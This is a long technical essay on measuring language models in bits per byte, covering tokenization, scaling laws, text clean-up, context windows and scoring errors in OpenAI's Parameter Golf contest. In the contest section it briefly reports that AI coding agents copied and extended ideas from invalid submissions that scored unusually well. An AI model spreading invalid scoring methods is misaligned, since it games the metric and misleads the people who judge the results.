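4. Compute the model's probability for each remaining sequence and add them up. The total is the probability that a text starts with *yummy*.
5. Group the sequences by the byte that comes after *yummy*. Where a sequence stops exactly at the end, use the model's next-token probabilities to see which byte follows. Each group's share of the total is the probability of that byte.

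Three sequences remain in the example: *yum* + *my*, *yum* + *myu*, and *yum* + *m* + *yum*. Suppose their probabilities are 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001, which add up to 0.008. In the last two, the byte after *yummy* is *u*. Suppose also that the model gives almost no probability to tokens starting with *u* after *yum* + *my*, because the tokenizer would normally have used *myu*. The naive method then puts the probability of *u* near zero, while the correct figure is 0.002/0.008, or 25%. No text is counted twice, because the canonical tokenization of any text that starts with *yummy* starts with exactly one of these sequences.

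A careful implementation of the method needs little extra computation. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that processes 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenization. Including every sequence that covers the text, canonical or not, would require processing about 2 × 10^30 tokens.

The saving comes from step 3, which discards the non-canonical sequences, so the conversion doesn't close the marginal gap. Over a complete text, the byte probabilities multiply to the canonical probability, apart from a small rescaling, so bits per byte hardly changes. The 2024 method by Vieira and colleagues also considers non-canonical sequences. It processes the text byte by byte and keeps the K most probable groups of partial tokenizations, so it estimates the marginal. Raising K from 2 to 128 barely changed their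 loss figures, which suggests that a few tokenizations are enough.

### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The naive method's error causes a practical difficulty called the prompt-boundary problem. When Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to *one* as the next word. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for *one* with the space attached, and the tokenizer uses it whenever the word follows a space. The training text therefore almost never contained a separate space token followed by the token for *one* without a space.

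The same thing happens inside words. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, gives *ld* a probability of about 0.0005 after the prompt "Hello wor". After "Hello" alone, it gives *world* a probability of 0.03, about 60 times higher, even though the shorter prompt contains less information.

A common fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model choose a replacement that starts with the same letters. Removing one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer makes the final *l* of "Hello, worl" its own token, so removing that token leaves *wor* in place, and GPT-2 then continues with "worlwide". If you instead add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that cover the prompt, about 98% of the probability is on *world*.

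This affects loss when testers cut a text at an arbitrary point and score only what follows, because each model's penalty then depends on where its tokenizer would have put the boundary. It matters more for generation. Phan and colleagues tested a code model on filling gaps in programs, where the prompt often stops partway through a name, and report an 18% improvement from byte-level prediction. This method did not change the model's parameters or its loss on complete texts.

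### The space before a word

Leading spaces also distort the probabilities of single words, which psycholinguists compare with reading times. In most vocabularies the space is part of the token that follows it, so the token for *car* marks where the word starts but not where it ends. The next token could be *port*, which would make the word *carport*. The probability of the *car* token therefore includes texts in which the word isn't *car*.

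The correction uses the probability that the next token starts something new, such as another word or a punctuation mark:

p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(new start after the word) / p(new start before the word)

Suppose that after *the*, a model gives the token *car* a probability of 0.02 and gives tokens that start something new a total of 0.95. After *the car*, it gives those tokens a total of 0.90. The probability of the word *car* after *the* is then 0.02 × 0.90/0.95, or about 0.019. Vieira and colleagues credit two 2024 papers, by Oh and Schuler and by Pimentel and Meister, with algorithms for the probabilities of words separated by spaces, though the algorithms rest on strong assumptions.

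Over a whole text, these corrections cancel except at the two ends, because the factor after one word is the same as the factor before the next. The space problem can therefore change which words appear to have high loss, but it has practically no effect on the loss over a long document.

### Could the gap reverse a ranking?

Every model's canonical loss is too high, but this distorts a comparison only if one model's is too high by more than the other's. If model A leads model B by 2%, counting all the tokenizations can put B ahead only if B's canonical loss is overstated by about two percentage points more than A's.

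Transcribed speeches are the worst case in Chirkova and colleagues' table, with a gap of 1.99% for GPT-2 and 0.23% for BLOOM. Scoring only one tokenization therefore favoured BLOOM. If BLOOM had led by 1.5%, counting all the tokenizations would have put GPT-2 slightly ahead. BLOOM actually led by 12%, so the order did not change. On news, the two models' gaps differed by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gaps were very large in the outlying 2024 results, but they were similar enough across the four models that the order stayed the same.

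For two strong models on ordinary English prose, the bias is probably too small to matter unless their losses differ by less than about half a percent. The two models in the *SuperBPE* comparison were only 0.2% apart, so their ranking means little. For tweets, code or languages with little training data, a margin of 2% is safer. These thresholds come from open models with at most a few billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. Their developers could check by scoring a few dozen near-canonical tokenizations of the test text. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

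## How a tokenizer changes the model and not only its score

A tokenizer affects training as well as scoring, so two identical networks trained with different tokenizers will learn different things. If one of them has a 3% shorter code length, the tokenizer may be the reason even when the measurement is exact.

### What changes during training

*SuperBPE* compares two 8-billion-parameter models that differ mainly in their tokenizers. Both vocabularies have 200,000 tokens. The ordinary tokenizer averages 4.46 bytes per token, while the superword tokenizer, which has single tokens for phrases such as *by the way*, averages 6.09.

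Longer tokens fit more text into the context, the preceding tokens a model can use. A context of 4,096 tokens holds about 18,300 bytes with the ordinary tokenizer and would hold about 24,900 with the superword one. More preceding text makes prediction easier, so the researchers cut the superword model's context to 3,000 tokens, which also holds about 18,300 bytes.

Longer tokens also save compute, because the network runs once per token. Processing a byte of text takes 3.75 billion operations with the ordinary tokenizer and 2.65 billion with the superword one.

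Each token in the vocabulary also needs its own parameters. The larger vocabulary increased the researchers' design from 7.3 billion parameters to 8.1 billion. In small models, the vocabulary can have more parameters than the rest of the model. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), the smallest models with an ordinary tokenizer have 25 million parameters in the main network and 82 million in the vocabulary.

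Finally, a tokenizer can make text easier or harder to learn. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to separate these effects by giving a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters the advantages of a tokenizer one at a time:

- Packing four bytes into each position for the first 50,000 training steps, so that the model trained on four times as much text for the same compute, lowered the loss substantially. The gain remained after they went back to single bytes.
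- Marking where each token starts also helped, even when they removed the marks at test time.
- About 70 million extra vocabulary-like parameters helped only a little.
- Training the model to predict whole tokens made it worse.

Marking where each token *ends* lowered the loss even more, but part of that gain is an artefact. The tokenizer needs to look ahead to decide where a token ends, so the mark contains information about the next byte that the loss doesn't account for. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the end marks at test time.

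### Three meanings of "the same training budget"

Two models can train on the same number of tokens, the same number of bytes or with the same compute, but usually only one of these at a time. Here is what each choice would mean for the *SuperBPE* pair, worked out from the paper's training figures:

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Text (terabytes) | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenizer | 330 | 1.47 | 17.2 |
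| Superword, equal tokens | 330 | 2.01 | 16.6 |
| Superword, equal bytes | 242 | 1.47 | 12.2 |
| Superword, equal compute | 341 | 2.08 | 17.2 |

The superword and ordinary models had equal parameters and equal training compute, so the superword model trained on 41% more text, but it still scored 0.2% worse in bits per byte. A second superword model, with 11.3 billion parameters, matched the ordinary model in training compute, in compute per byte at inference, and approximately in bytes of training text. It scored 0.7445 bits per byte, 0.3% better than the ordinary model's 0.7465. Which tokenizer scores better therefore depends on whether the models have equal parameters or use equal compute per byte at inference.

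Gaps this small wouldn't mean much by themselves. But the same order appeared in smaller models trained for a long time relative to their size, and the gaps grew with further training. In short training runs, both superword versions beat the ordinary one.

The choice of budget matters more when one of the models works on bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with 1.28 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, on either tokens averaging 4.5 bytes or single bytes. Processing a byte takes about as much compute as processing a token, so the byte-level model needs nearly five times as much for the same text.

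Suppose that the token model trains on 40 billion tokens, or 180 GB of text. The paper's fitted curves put its loss at about 1.015 bits per byte. They give the byte-level model:

- 1.03 with the same number of tokens (40 GB of text)
- 1.04 with the same compute (37 GB)
- 0.975 with the same text (180 GB)

The byte-level model therefore loses under two definitions of "the same budget" and wins under the third.

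The networks in this study have a fixed size. At equal compute, the two curves cross at around 10²¹ FLOP, and beyond that the byte-level model is ahead. This doesn't show that bytes are the better choice at large scale, because a developer with more compute would normally train a larger token model instead of training a small one for longer. *Byte Language Models* uses the best model size for each compute budget, and its token models had lower loss at every budget tested. Its byte-level models were ahead only at equal parameter counts.

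### The case for larger vocabularies

In 2024, the best-known result on this subject was that most models had too few tokens in their vocabularies. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, varied the vocabulary from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens, and looked for the best size at each compute budget. They adapted the usual rule for training compute:

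training compute ≈ 6 × (other parameters + vocabulary size × width) × characters × tokens per character

A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but adds parameters to the model. In a model with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens shortens the encoded text by nearly 3% and adds a bit over 1% to the parameters, so processing the same text takes about 1.5% less compute. Once the vocabulary is very large, further growth saves almost no tokens but still adds parameters, and the rarest tokens occur too seldom for the model to learn them well.

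"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" concluded that the best vocabulary size grows with the compute budget, though more slowly than the rest of the model. It recommended at least 216,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had 32,000. To check this approach, the researchers used equal compute to train 3-billion-parameter models with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and of the recommended size. The recommended size raised the average score on seven tasks by 0.6 to 1.3 points, depending on the length of training. The largest advertised gain, from 29.1 to 32.0 on the science quiz ARC-Challenge, is only about one and a half times its standard error.

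These conclusions depend on the unigram-normalized loss, the measure mentioned earlier that subtracts the loss of a model that knows only token frequencies:

unigram-normalized loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln [ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ) ]

The score is normally negative. Suppose a model gives *chocolate* a probability of 1/8 and the word makes up one in 10,000 tokens. Its score is −ln((1/8) / (1/10,000)) = −ln(1,250), or −7.1 nats. Now split the word into *choc* and *olate*, with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 and frequencies of one in 8,000 and one in 9,000. The average is −8.0 nats per token, which looks better, although the model still gives the whole word a probability of 1/8. The score improves because guessing from token frequencies gives the two fragments together a much lower probability than it gave the whole word.

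Tao and colleagues tested unigram-normalized loss against task scores. Among models with the same main network and different vocabularies, better task scores went with lower unigram-normalized loss, as they should, but with *higher* loss per token. This is a good argument against loss per token, but it doesn't show that the new measure is better than bits per byte. The other supporting evidence was a close correlation with bits per character, which mostly disappeared once model size was held constant.

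Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give the best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions the same score, and also give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte can give untrained models different scores, while the unigram-normalized loss can give different scores to identical predictions. The second fault is more serious when the aim is to compare how well two models predict a text.

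### Scaling laws measured in bytes

Limisiewicz and colleagues asked a similar question in 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 1,308 models with up to about 7 billion parameters, measured training text in bytes, and varied the number of bytes per token largely separately from the size of the vocabulary. One way they did this was to disable 90% of an ordinary tokenizer's merges while leaving the vocabulary's parameters in place. The best bits per byte at each compute budget were:

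| Training compute (FLOP) | Characters (1.01 bytes per token) | 90% disabled (3.71) | Ordinary (4.57) | Superword (6.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.2678 | 1.0819 | 1.0635 | 1.0682 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0519 | 0.9554 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 |
| 10²¹ | 0.9253 | 0.8665 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.9027 | 0.8466 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

The tokenizer with shorter tokens starts 1.7% behind the ordinary one and ends 0.15% ahead. That lead is too small to rely on, and the researchers base their conclusion on the trend across all budgets, which favours shorter tokens as compute grows. They suspect that shorter tokens help because the network runs more often on the same text. *Byte Language Models* supports this explanation, since running a token model's layers four times for each token closed most of its gap to the byte-level model.

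The disagreement with the 2024 result has several likely causes. The earlier study changed the length of tokens by changing the size of the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary takes up a large share of a small model's compute but very little of a large one's, and that alone would make the best vocabulary size appear to grow with scale. The study also gave every model the same number of tokens of context, so models with longer tokens had more text to work from. I find the 2026 design more convincing on both points. But its largest runs used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the leading laboratories train with thousands of times as much, so the trend may not continue that far.

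The tokenizer also changes how many tokens a model of a given size should get. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best ratio in English is about 60 *bytes* per parameter, almost regardless of the tokenizer. For a network with a billion parameters outside the vocabulary, that is 60 GB of text, or about 13 billion tokens with the ordinary tokenizer, 10 billion with the superword one and 59 billion with single characters. Two laboratories that follow the 20-token rule with different tokenizers are therefore giving their models different amounts of text.

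### Bytes and learned chunks

One way to reduce the compute that byte-level models use on long sequences is to group the bytes inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer, from Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), divides text into patches of varying length, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The largest part of the network runs once per patch, so the model uses more compute on the harder parts of a text. When training compute was controlled, it matched models with ordinary tokenizers at up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of text. For the same inference compute, it improved faster than they did, because longer patches free up compute for a larger network.

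Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced H-Net in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. The model learns during training where to divide text into chunks. They matched all their models in bytes per training batch and in compute per byte, so they did not have to choose between equal text and equal compute. Limisiewicz and colleagues read the work on such models as showing that they can overtake ordinary token models with enough training compute.

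These comparisons still require a conversion to bits per byte, which can add its own error. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which builds on H-Net, equates 1,732 tokens with 8,192 bytes, or 4.73 bytes per token, and uses that ratio to convert the token model's perplexity. If the true ratio on the test text were 4.6, the token model's bits per byte would come out nearly 3% too low, an error larger than many of the differences researchers try to detect in such studies.

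The most closely matched pair of models comes from Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained a token model and a byte-level model with fixed four-byte patches on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Both models have roughly 350 million parameters, and their training compute was within about 2%. The token model scored 0.916 bits per byte and the byte-level model 0.963, which is 5.2% worse. The gap had been more than twice as large after 2 billion bytes, so longer training might have closed it. They trained each model only once, and fixed patches are cruder than the flexible ones in the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net.

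Their experiment also shows how context length can distort a comparison. The researchers trained the token model with 512 tokens of context, which held only about 900 bytes of code because its tokens are short in code. When both models had the same preceding text, the token model did better on code, with 0.600 bits per byte against 0.656. When they tested it on 2,048-byte windows, which exceeded its training context, its figure rose to 0.843 and the byte-level model appeared to win easily.

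### Bits per byte and task scores

In *SuperBPE*, the 8-billion-parameter superword model has slightly worse bits per byte than the ordinary model, but it averages 43.8% on 30 tasks, compared with the ordinary model's 39.8%, and scores higher on 25 of them.

The researchers attribute this to a difference in how loss is distributed across the two models' predictions. The ordinary model makes many very easy predictions of *the*, *of* and *to*, which the superword tokenizer often merges into longer tokens. Without those three tokens, the superword model would have the lower loss by 0.02 bits per byte. The superword model also makes fewer very bad predictions, and the words that decide a task tend to be hard to predict.

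This is plausible, but the gains are uneven. Four multiple-choice tests account for most of the difference, with gains of 15 to 21 points each. On three tests where the model writes out answers to factual questions, the difference is about one point or less. So the superword model may mainly be better at the multiple-choice format, with little more factual knowledge than the ordinary model.

Schaeffer and Koyejo looked for the same disagreement between bits per byte and test scores in a much larger set of models, which other researchers had made by training one network design with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. If lower bits per byte meant higher scores, the two would be strongly negatively correlated. The correlations were 0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematics. They are weak partly because of noise, since scores varied only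 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as they would between repeated runs.

They also give a reason to expect weak correlations. Take a question about what equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs, with *breathing mask* as the right answer among four options. The code length of that answer has two main parts. One depends on the total probability the model gives the four options, and the other depends on the right answer's share of that total. Accuracy depends only on the shares. Suppose one model gives the four options a total probability of 1/1,000 and puts 70% of that on the right answer, for a code length of 10.5 bits. Another gives them 1/500 and puts 60% on the right answer, for 9.7 bits. The second model has the lower loss but is worse at telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Across 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the part that depends on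 the options' total probability.

Properties of the tokenizer itself don't reliably predict task scores either. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposed measures of tokenizer quality on 159 models in nine languages and found none that did so consistently.

A single score also doesn't show which tasks each model does better. In Maliyawala and Lisal's pair, the byte-level model had worse bits per byte but scored 53.7% on a test of manipulating letters, compared with 40.0% for the token model. The token model was better at recalling facts, scoring 16.5% to the byte-level model's 7.0%. *Byte Language Models* also reports a byte-level advantage in spelling. With a billion parameters, its byte-level model scored 99.6% on a word-manipulation test and its token model scored 76.4%.

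The advantage a tokenizer gives an untrained model can't be used as a fixed correction to the trained model's score, because training can remove almost all of it. For the two *SuperBPE* tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo measured that advantage at 0.88 bits per byte in favour of superwords. After training, the difference was 0.0017 in favour of the ordinary tokenizer. The two measurements used different texts, but the change is far too large for that to explain it.

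If a model with a new tokenizer scores 2% lower in bits per byte on the same text with the same context, it predicts that text better. The improvement may come from the tokenizer, the network or the training, and it may not carry over to downstream tasks. To isolate the network's contribution, a laboratory would have to train the old and new network designs with the same tokenizer and report how much text and compute each used.

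## Text clean-up and scoring rules

So far we have assumed that both models predict the same text with the same context. But testers often clean the text first, then choose how much of it the model can use for each prediction. Either choice can change a score by several percent.

### When two strings become one

Suppose a source of text produces *x²* half of the time and *x2* the other half. By Shannon's theorem, a lossless code must use at least one bit on average to record which string it was. But if the tokenizer first applies NFKC, a standard Unicode clean-up that replaces characters such as the raised ² with plain equivalents, both strings become *x2*. The model learns to give *x2* a probability of 1, so it scores 0 bits per byte.

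No compressor could achieve that score, because the receiver gets *x2* either way and can't restore the original. The system in effect gives two texts a probability of 1 each, but the probabilities of all possible texts can't total more than 1. Dividing by the right number of bytes doesn't help, since the error is in the code length. A valid score must include the missing bit. The two strings take three and two bytes in UTF-8, an average of 2.5, so the correct score is 1/2.5, or 0.4 bits per byte.

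Lower-casing has the same effect, as with *Polish* and *polish* earlier. A tokenizer can also lose information even if its documentation calls it lossless. *SentencePiece* (2018), which describes a widely used program for building tokenizers, defines lossless tokenization as keeping everything needed to reproduce the *normalized* text. If normalization has turned *x²* into *x2*, a tokenizer that is lossless in this sense still can't recover the original file.

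Clean-up that discards information normally reduces the total bits a model needs to encode a text, but it can still raise bits per byte. Suppose a Python program of 1,000 bytes includes 200 bytes of indentation. A model needs 500 bits to encode the file, only 20 of them for the indentation, which is easy to predict. The correct score is 0.50 bits per byte. Testers who strip the indentation and divide the remaining 480 bits by the original 1,000 bytes get 0.48. If they divide by the remaining 800 bytes, they get 0.60.

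Something similar probably explains the scores on two old compression benchmarks, enwik8 and text8. The first is raw Wikipedia text with its markup, and the second is Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, lists the best earlier results as 0.99 bits per byte on enwik8 and 1.08 bits per character on text8, where a character is one byte. The clean-up removed capitals and punctuation, which took bits to encode, but also a lot of repetitive markup that took very few.

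### Penn Treebank and WikiText

For years, researchers compared language models on the Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text. The version most of them used is all lower case and has no punctuation. One symbol stands for every number, and another for every word outside a vocabulary of 10,000.

The unknown-word symbol makes the loss of a model trained on this text look too low. If 5% of the words are unknown and a model would need another 13 bits to identify each one, the symbol lowers the loss by 0.65 bits per word, averaged over the whole text. A model with a perplexity of 60 would then have a perplexity of about 94 if it had to predict the actual words.

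WikiText, a 2016 collection of Wikipedia articles, keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, but still replaces rare words with an unknown-word symbol. It also puts spaces around punctuation marks and writes *state-of-the-art* as "state @-@ of @-@ the @-@ art".

These conventions have the opposite effect on a model trained on ordinary text. The unknown-word symbol occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so GPT-2 uses many bits to encode it. The detached commas are also unusual in ordinary text.

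Radford and colleagues therefore reversed as much of the formatting as they could before scoring, for instance by rejoining punctuation to words. They used only invertible rules, so the original file could be recovered exactly and the code length remained valid. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. They don't report the gain for each dataset, but drops from 20.0 to 17.5 and from 40.8 to 35.8 would each be about 0.13 nats per word, or roughly 4% of the loss.

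The correction's effect is large enough to change a ranking. On WikiText-103, the larger version of WikiText, the largest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 17.5 and the best earlier model had 18.3. If the reported range holds for this dataset, GPT-2 would have scored at least 20 without the correction and come second. On the Penn Treebank, it would still have come first because its lead was larger (35.8 against 46.5).

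### Word-level scores from subword models

Earlier results on both benchmarks were perplexities per word, so researchers had to convert the scores of models that predict parts of words. The conversion requires a reversible tokenizer, as *Universal Language Model Fine-Tuning with Subword Tokenization for Polish* (2018) points out. *Megatron-LM* (2019) uses the formula for perplexity per word given earlier, counting each token in the dataset's original word-level version as a word.

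The WikiText-103 test set has about 246,000 words by the dataset's own count, which includes every detached comma and unknown-word symbol. The tokenizer in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) splits it into 261,000 tokens, so a loss of 2.80 nats per token (perplexity 16.4) is 2.98 nats per word (perplexity 19.6). To get the per-word loss, testers have to divide the total loss by the dataset's original word count, even after they reverse its formatting.

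Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens instead of words makes a model look better against published word-level results. skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) notes that Hugging Face's worked example on WikiText-2 averages over GPT-2's tokens, not words.

### Where a document starts and ends

The first token of a document has no text before it, so testers usually give the model a special start-of-text token and have it predict the first real token from that. If they leave the first token unscored but still count its bytes, bits per byte comes out too low. For example, if the loss on the first token is 8 nats and the total loss on a 500-token document is 1,250 nats, bits per byte is 0.6% too low. In a 50-token document with the same average loss, the error is 6.4%. Leaving the first token unscored also favours tokenizers with longer tokens, because more of the text goes unscored.

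Leaving out the start-of-text token can raise the loss of a model that always had one in training. cmeister warns about this in *Tokenizer ablations*, a set of 220 models trained with different tokenizers. Every training document began with the token, but the released tokenizer files don't add it. Unless users add it themselves, the model receives input unlike anything in its training.

Special tokens also affect the bits-per-byte score, because they aren't part of the text. If testers include the loss on an end-of-text token, they add bits without adding bytes, which raises the score, mostly for short documents. In nanochat, a small open training project, the scoring code (*loss_eval*) gives special tokens a length of zero bytes and leaves them out of the calculation.

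Testers who join documents end to end let the model use the end of one document as context for the start of the next. This is normal for a model trained on joined documents, but it may make the predictions of other models worse. Some datasets have context removed before testers receive them. The One Billion Word benchmark, for example, shuffles its sentences, so the previous sentence doesn't help predict the next. The largest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 42.2 on this benchmark, compared with 21.8 for the best earlier model. Radford and colleagues think GPT-2 did worse partly because of the shuffling and partly because of the size of the benchmark's own training set.

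### Windows and context

A model can use only a limited number of preceding tokens, so testers have to divide long documents into windows. The simplest method is to score consecutive blocks separately. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a context of 2,048 tokens. The first window scores tokens 1 to 2,048, the second scores tokens 2,049 to 4,096, and the third scores the remaining 404. The model then has to predict token 4,097 from only one of the 4,096 tokens before it.

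*Shortformer* (2020) calls this problem the early token curse. The remedy is to overlap the windows and count only the later predictions in each. In an example from *Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (2020), windows of ten tokens overlap by three. The first window covers tokens 1 to 10 and predicts tokens 2 to 11. The second covers tokens 8 to 17, and only its predictions of tokens 12 to 18 count. The model therefore predicts token 12 from tokens 8 to 11, rather than from token 11 alone as it would without the overlap.

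If the window has L tokens and moves forward S tokens at a time, every prediction after the first window has at least L − S + 1 tokens of context. This takes up to L/S times as much computation.

Suppose a model's loss averages 4.0 nats on the first 64 tokens of a window, 2.7 on the next 448 and 2.4 after that. On a long document, these (made-up) figures give:

| Window (tokens) | Step (tokens) | Loss (nats per token) | Tokens processed per token scored |
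|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 2.86 | 1 |
| 512 | 64 | 2.70 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2.52 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 512 | 2.40 | 4 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 2.43 | 1 |

The highest loss is 19% above the lowest, even though every row uses the same model and text. Short windows raise the loss because more tokens fall near the start of a window and because no token has a long context. Overlapping the windows solves only the first problem, so the loss with 512-token windows doesn't fall below 2.70.

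Scoring a text in separate windows favours models with longer contexts, because fewer of their predictions fall near the start of a window, where there is little earlier text to draw on. EleutherAI's evaluation software still scores this way because the method is standard and takes less compute, and because the penalty from missing context shrinks as windows get longer. A lower loss with longer windows doesn't prove that a model makes good use of distant text. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced a method that lets a model process longer inputs than it had in training. The model's loss fell as inputs got longer, but the paper attributes most of the drop to fewer predictions near the start of a window.

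Cutting a document off at the end of one window raises the average loss, because the dropped tokens would have had the most context. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026), which tests models trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, uses rolling windows to cover all of a longer document.

### How a current toolkit does it

Marin, an open project that develops language models, publishes software that compares two models in bits per byte. According to Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, it works like this:

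1. Both models receive the same UTF-8 documents, and each splits them with its own tokenizer.
2. The software computes the loss of every token and maps it back onto the bytes of the document.
3. It reports bits per byte for each collection of text, such as a type of code or a set of web pages.
4. It subtracts the second model's score from the first's, so a positive gap means that the first model is worse on that collection.

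Because the software maps losses to bytes, testers can also score only part of a document. For example, they can have a model read a question and score only the bytes of the answer.

By default, the software scores at most 256 documents per collection and 32 KiB of each. Those limits are the same for every model, but the maximum evaluation length is set in tokens, at 4,096. Models A and B from the earlier example averaged 4.5 and 3.9 bytes per token. If testers divide a 32 KiB document into windows of the maximum length, model A needs two windows, while model B needs three and has one more cold start. A limit in bytes would avoid this difference.

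The documentation also warns that base models are sensitive to chat-style labels in the text, and that an online dataset can change between tests unless the tester fixes its version.

### Errors in a public contest

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest in spring 2026 tested these rules heavily. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model that fitted into 16 MB, including code. The lowest bits per byte on a fixed set of held-out web text won. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Participants could choose their tokenizer and the length of text they used at evaluation, but submissions with a new tokenizer are checked much more closely, according to the contest's rules page, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*.

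*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed 1,430 scored submissions to a contest. One of the largest early gains came from changing the scoring method, without changing any model. The starter code scored separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Overlapping windows with a step of 64 gave each scored token 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte, at 16 times the computation. That reduction is 2.6% of the starting score of 1.2244, and about a fifth of the total improvement to 1.058 during the contest.

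One participant, leon2k2k2k, recounts in a blog post also called *Parameter Golf* that somebody submitted a tokenizer that converted all text to lower case, and that a ruling disallowed it because it lost the capitals. A later tokenizer, CaseOps, kept them. It splits "The NASA launched" into a marker for an initial capital, *the*, a marker for all capitals, *nasa* and *launched*. The model has to predict the markers, so the code length includes the bits needed to encode the capitals, and the score still divides by the bytes of the original text. OpenAI accepted CaseOps and praised it as creative. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that submissions with "CaseOps/Casefold" scored 0.135 better on average. But this figure combines lossy and lossless methods, and these entries came late, when most other parts of the models had improved too.

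The clearest byte-counting error came from the space before a word. The scoring code looks up the length of each token in a table and adds one byte for a leading space where there is one. One submission's table already included that byte, so the code counted it twice. abi2024, in *agent-pgolf*, published an audit tool that recounts the bytes:

| | Flawed count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the test text | 176,332,748 | 151,080,891 |
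| Bytes per token | 4.35 | 3.73 |
| Bits per byte | 1.011 | 1.180 |

The extra 25 million bytes are about 0.62 per token, which makes sense if most tokens start with a space. A correctly scored entry that the audit uses as its reference reached 1.072. The error made a result that was 0.11 worse than that entry look 0.06 better. The submission's author disclosed the bug and put the inflation at 17.5% instead of 16.7%. The tool checks only the table of byte lengths, so a submission can pass and still have a wrong loss.

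Other submissions miscalculated the probabilities themselves. Some combined a neural network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time, and claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. To get byte probabilities from the network, they gave each byte of a token p^(1/n), where p is the token's probability and n is its number of bytes. Suppose four two-byte tokens start with different letters and each has a probability of 1/4. Each first letter then gets a probability of 1/2, and the four add up to 2. As with *x²* and *x2*, the total is more than 1, so no code could match the score. leon2k2k2k reports that the gain disappeared when the probabilities were calculated correctly.

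This casts some doubt on one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's main findings, that blending in n-gram statistics, which predict text from counts of short sequences, helped competitive submissions more than any other technique. They excluded scores below 0.9 as suspicious, but participants reported most of the remaining scores themselves, and the sample could still include invalid scores between 0.9 and 1.0. According to leon2k2k2k, some of the n-gram submissions also used the token being predicted to determine whether to adjust its probability.

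Several of the best valid entries continued to train during the test. This is legitimate if the model scores each passage before training on it, because a receiver could decode the passage and then make the same update. But the model has then adapted to the test text, so its score isn't comparable with that of a model whose parameters stay fixed.

Most participants used AI coding agents, and OpenAI found that when an invalid submission scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. The scoring of valid models also had mistakes late in the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe an off-by-one error in the handling of start-of-text tokens that made scores too high for documents starting near the edge of a block.

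## What a byte holds in different languages and kinds of text

Bits per byte can be used to compare models on the same text, but not to compare scores across different texts. The number of bytes in a text depends on its writing system and on how much of it is indentation or boilerplate. A model can therefore score 0.4 bits per byte on one text and 0.8 on another without being any better at predicting the first.

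### How UTF-8 uses its bytes

Unicode assigns a number to every character, and UTF-8 encodes that number in one to four bytes, with shorter codes for lower numbers. English letters have low numbers and take one byte each, while Cyrillic letters take two. Most characters in Chinese and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, take three. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) describes the layout of a three-byte character. The first byte starts with the bits 1110, which signal the length, and the other two each start with 10. These markers use eight of the 24 bits, leaving 16 to identify the character.

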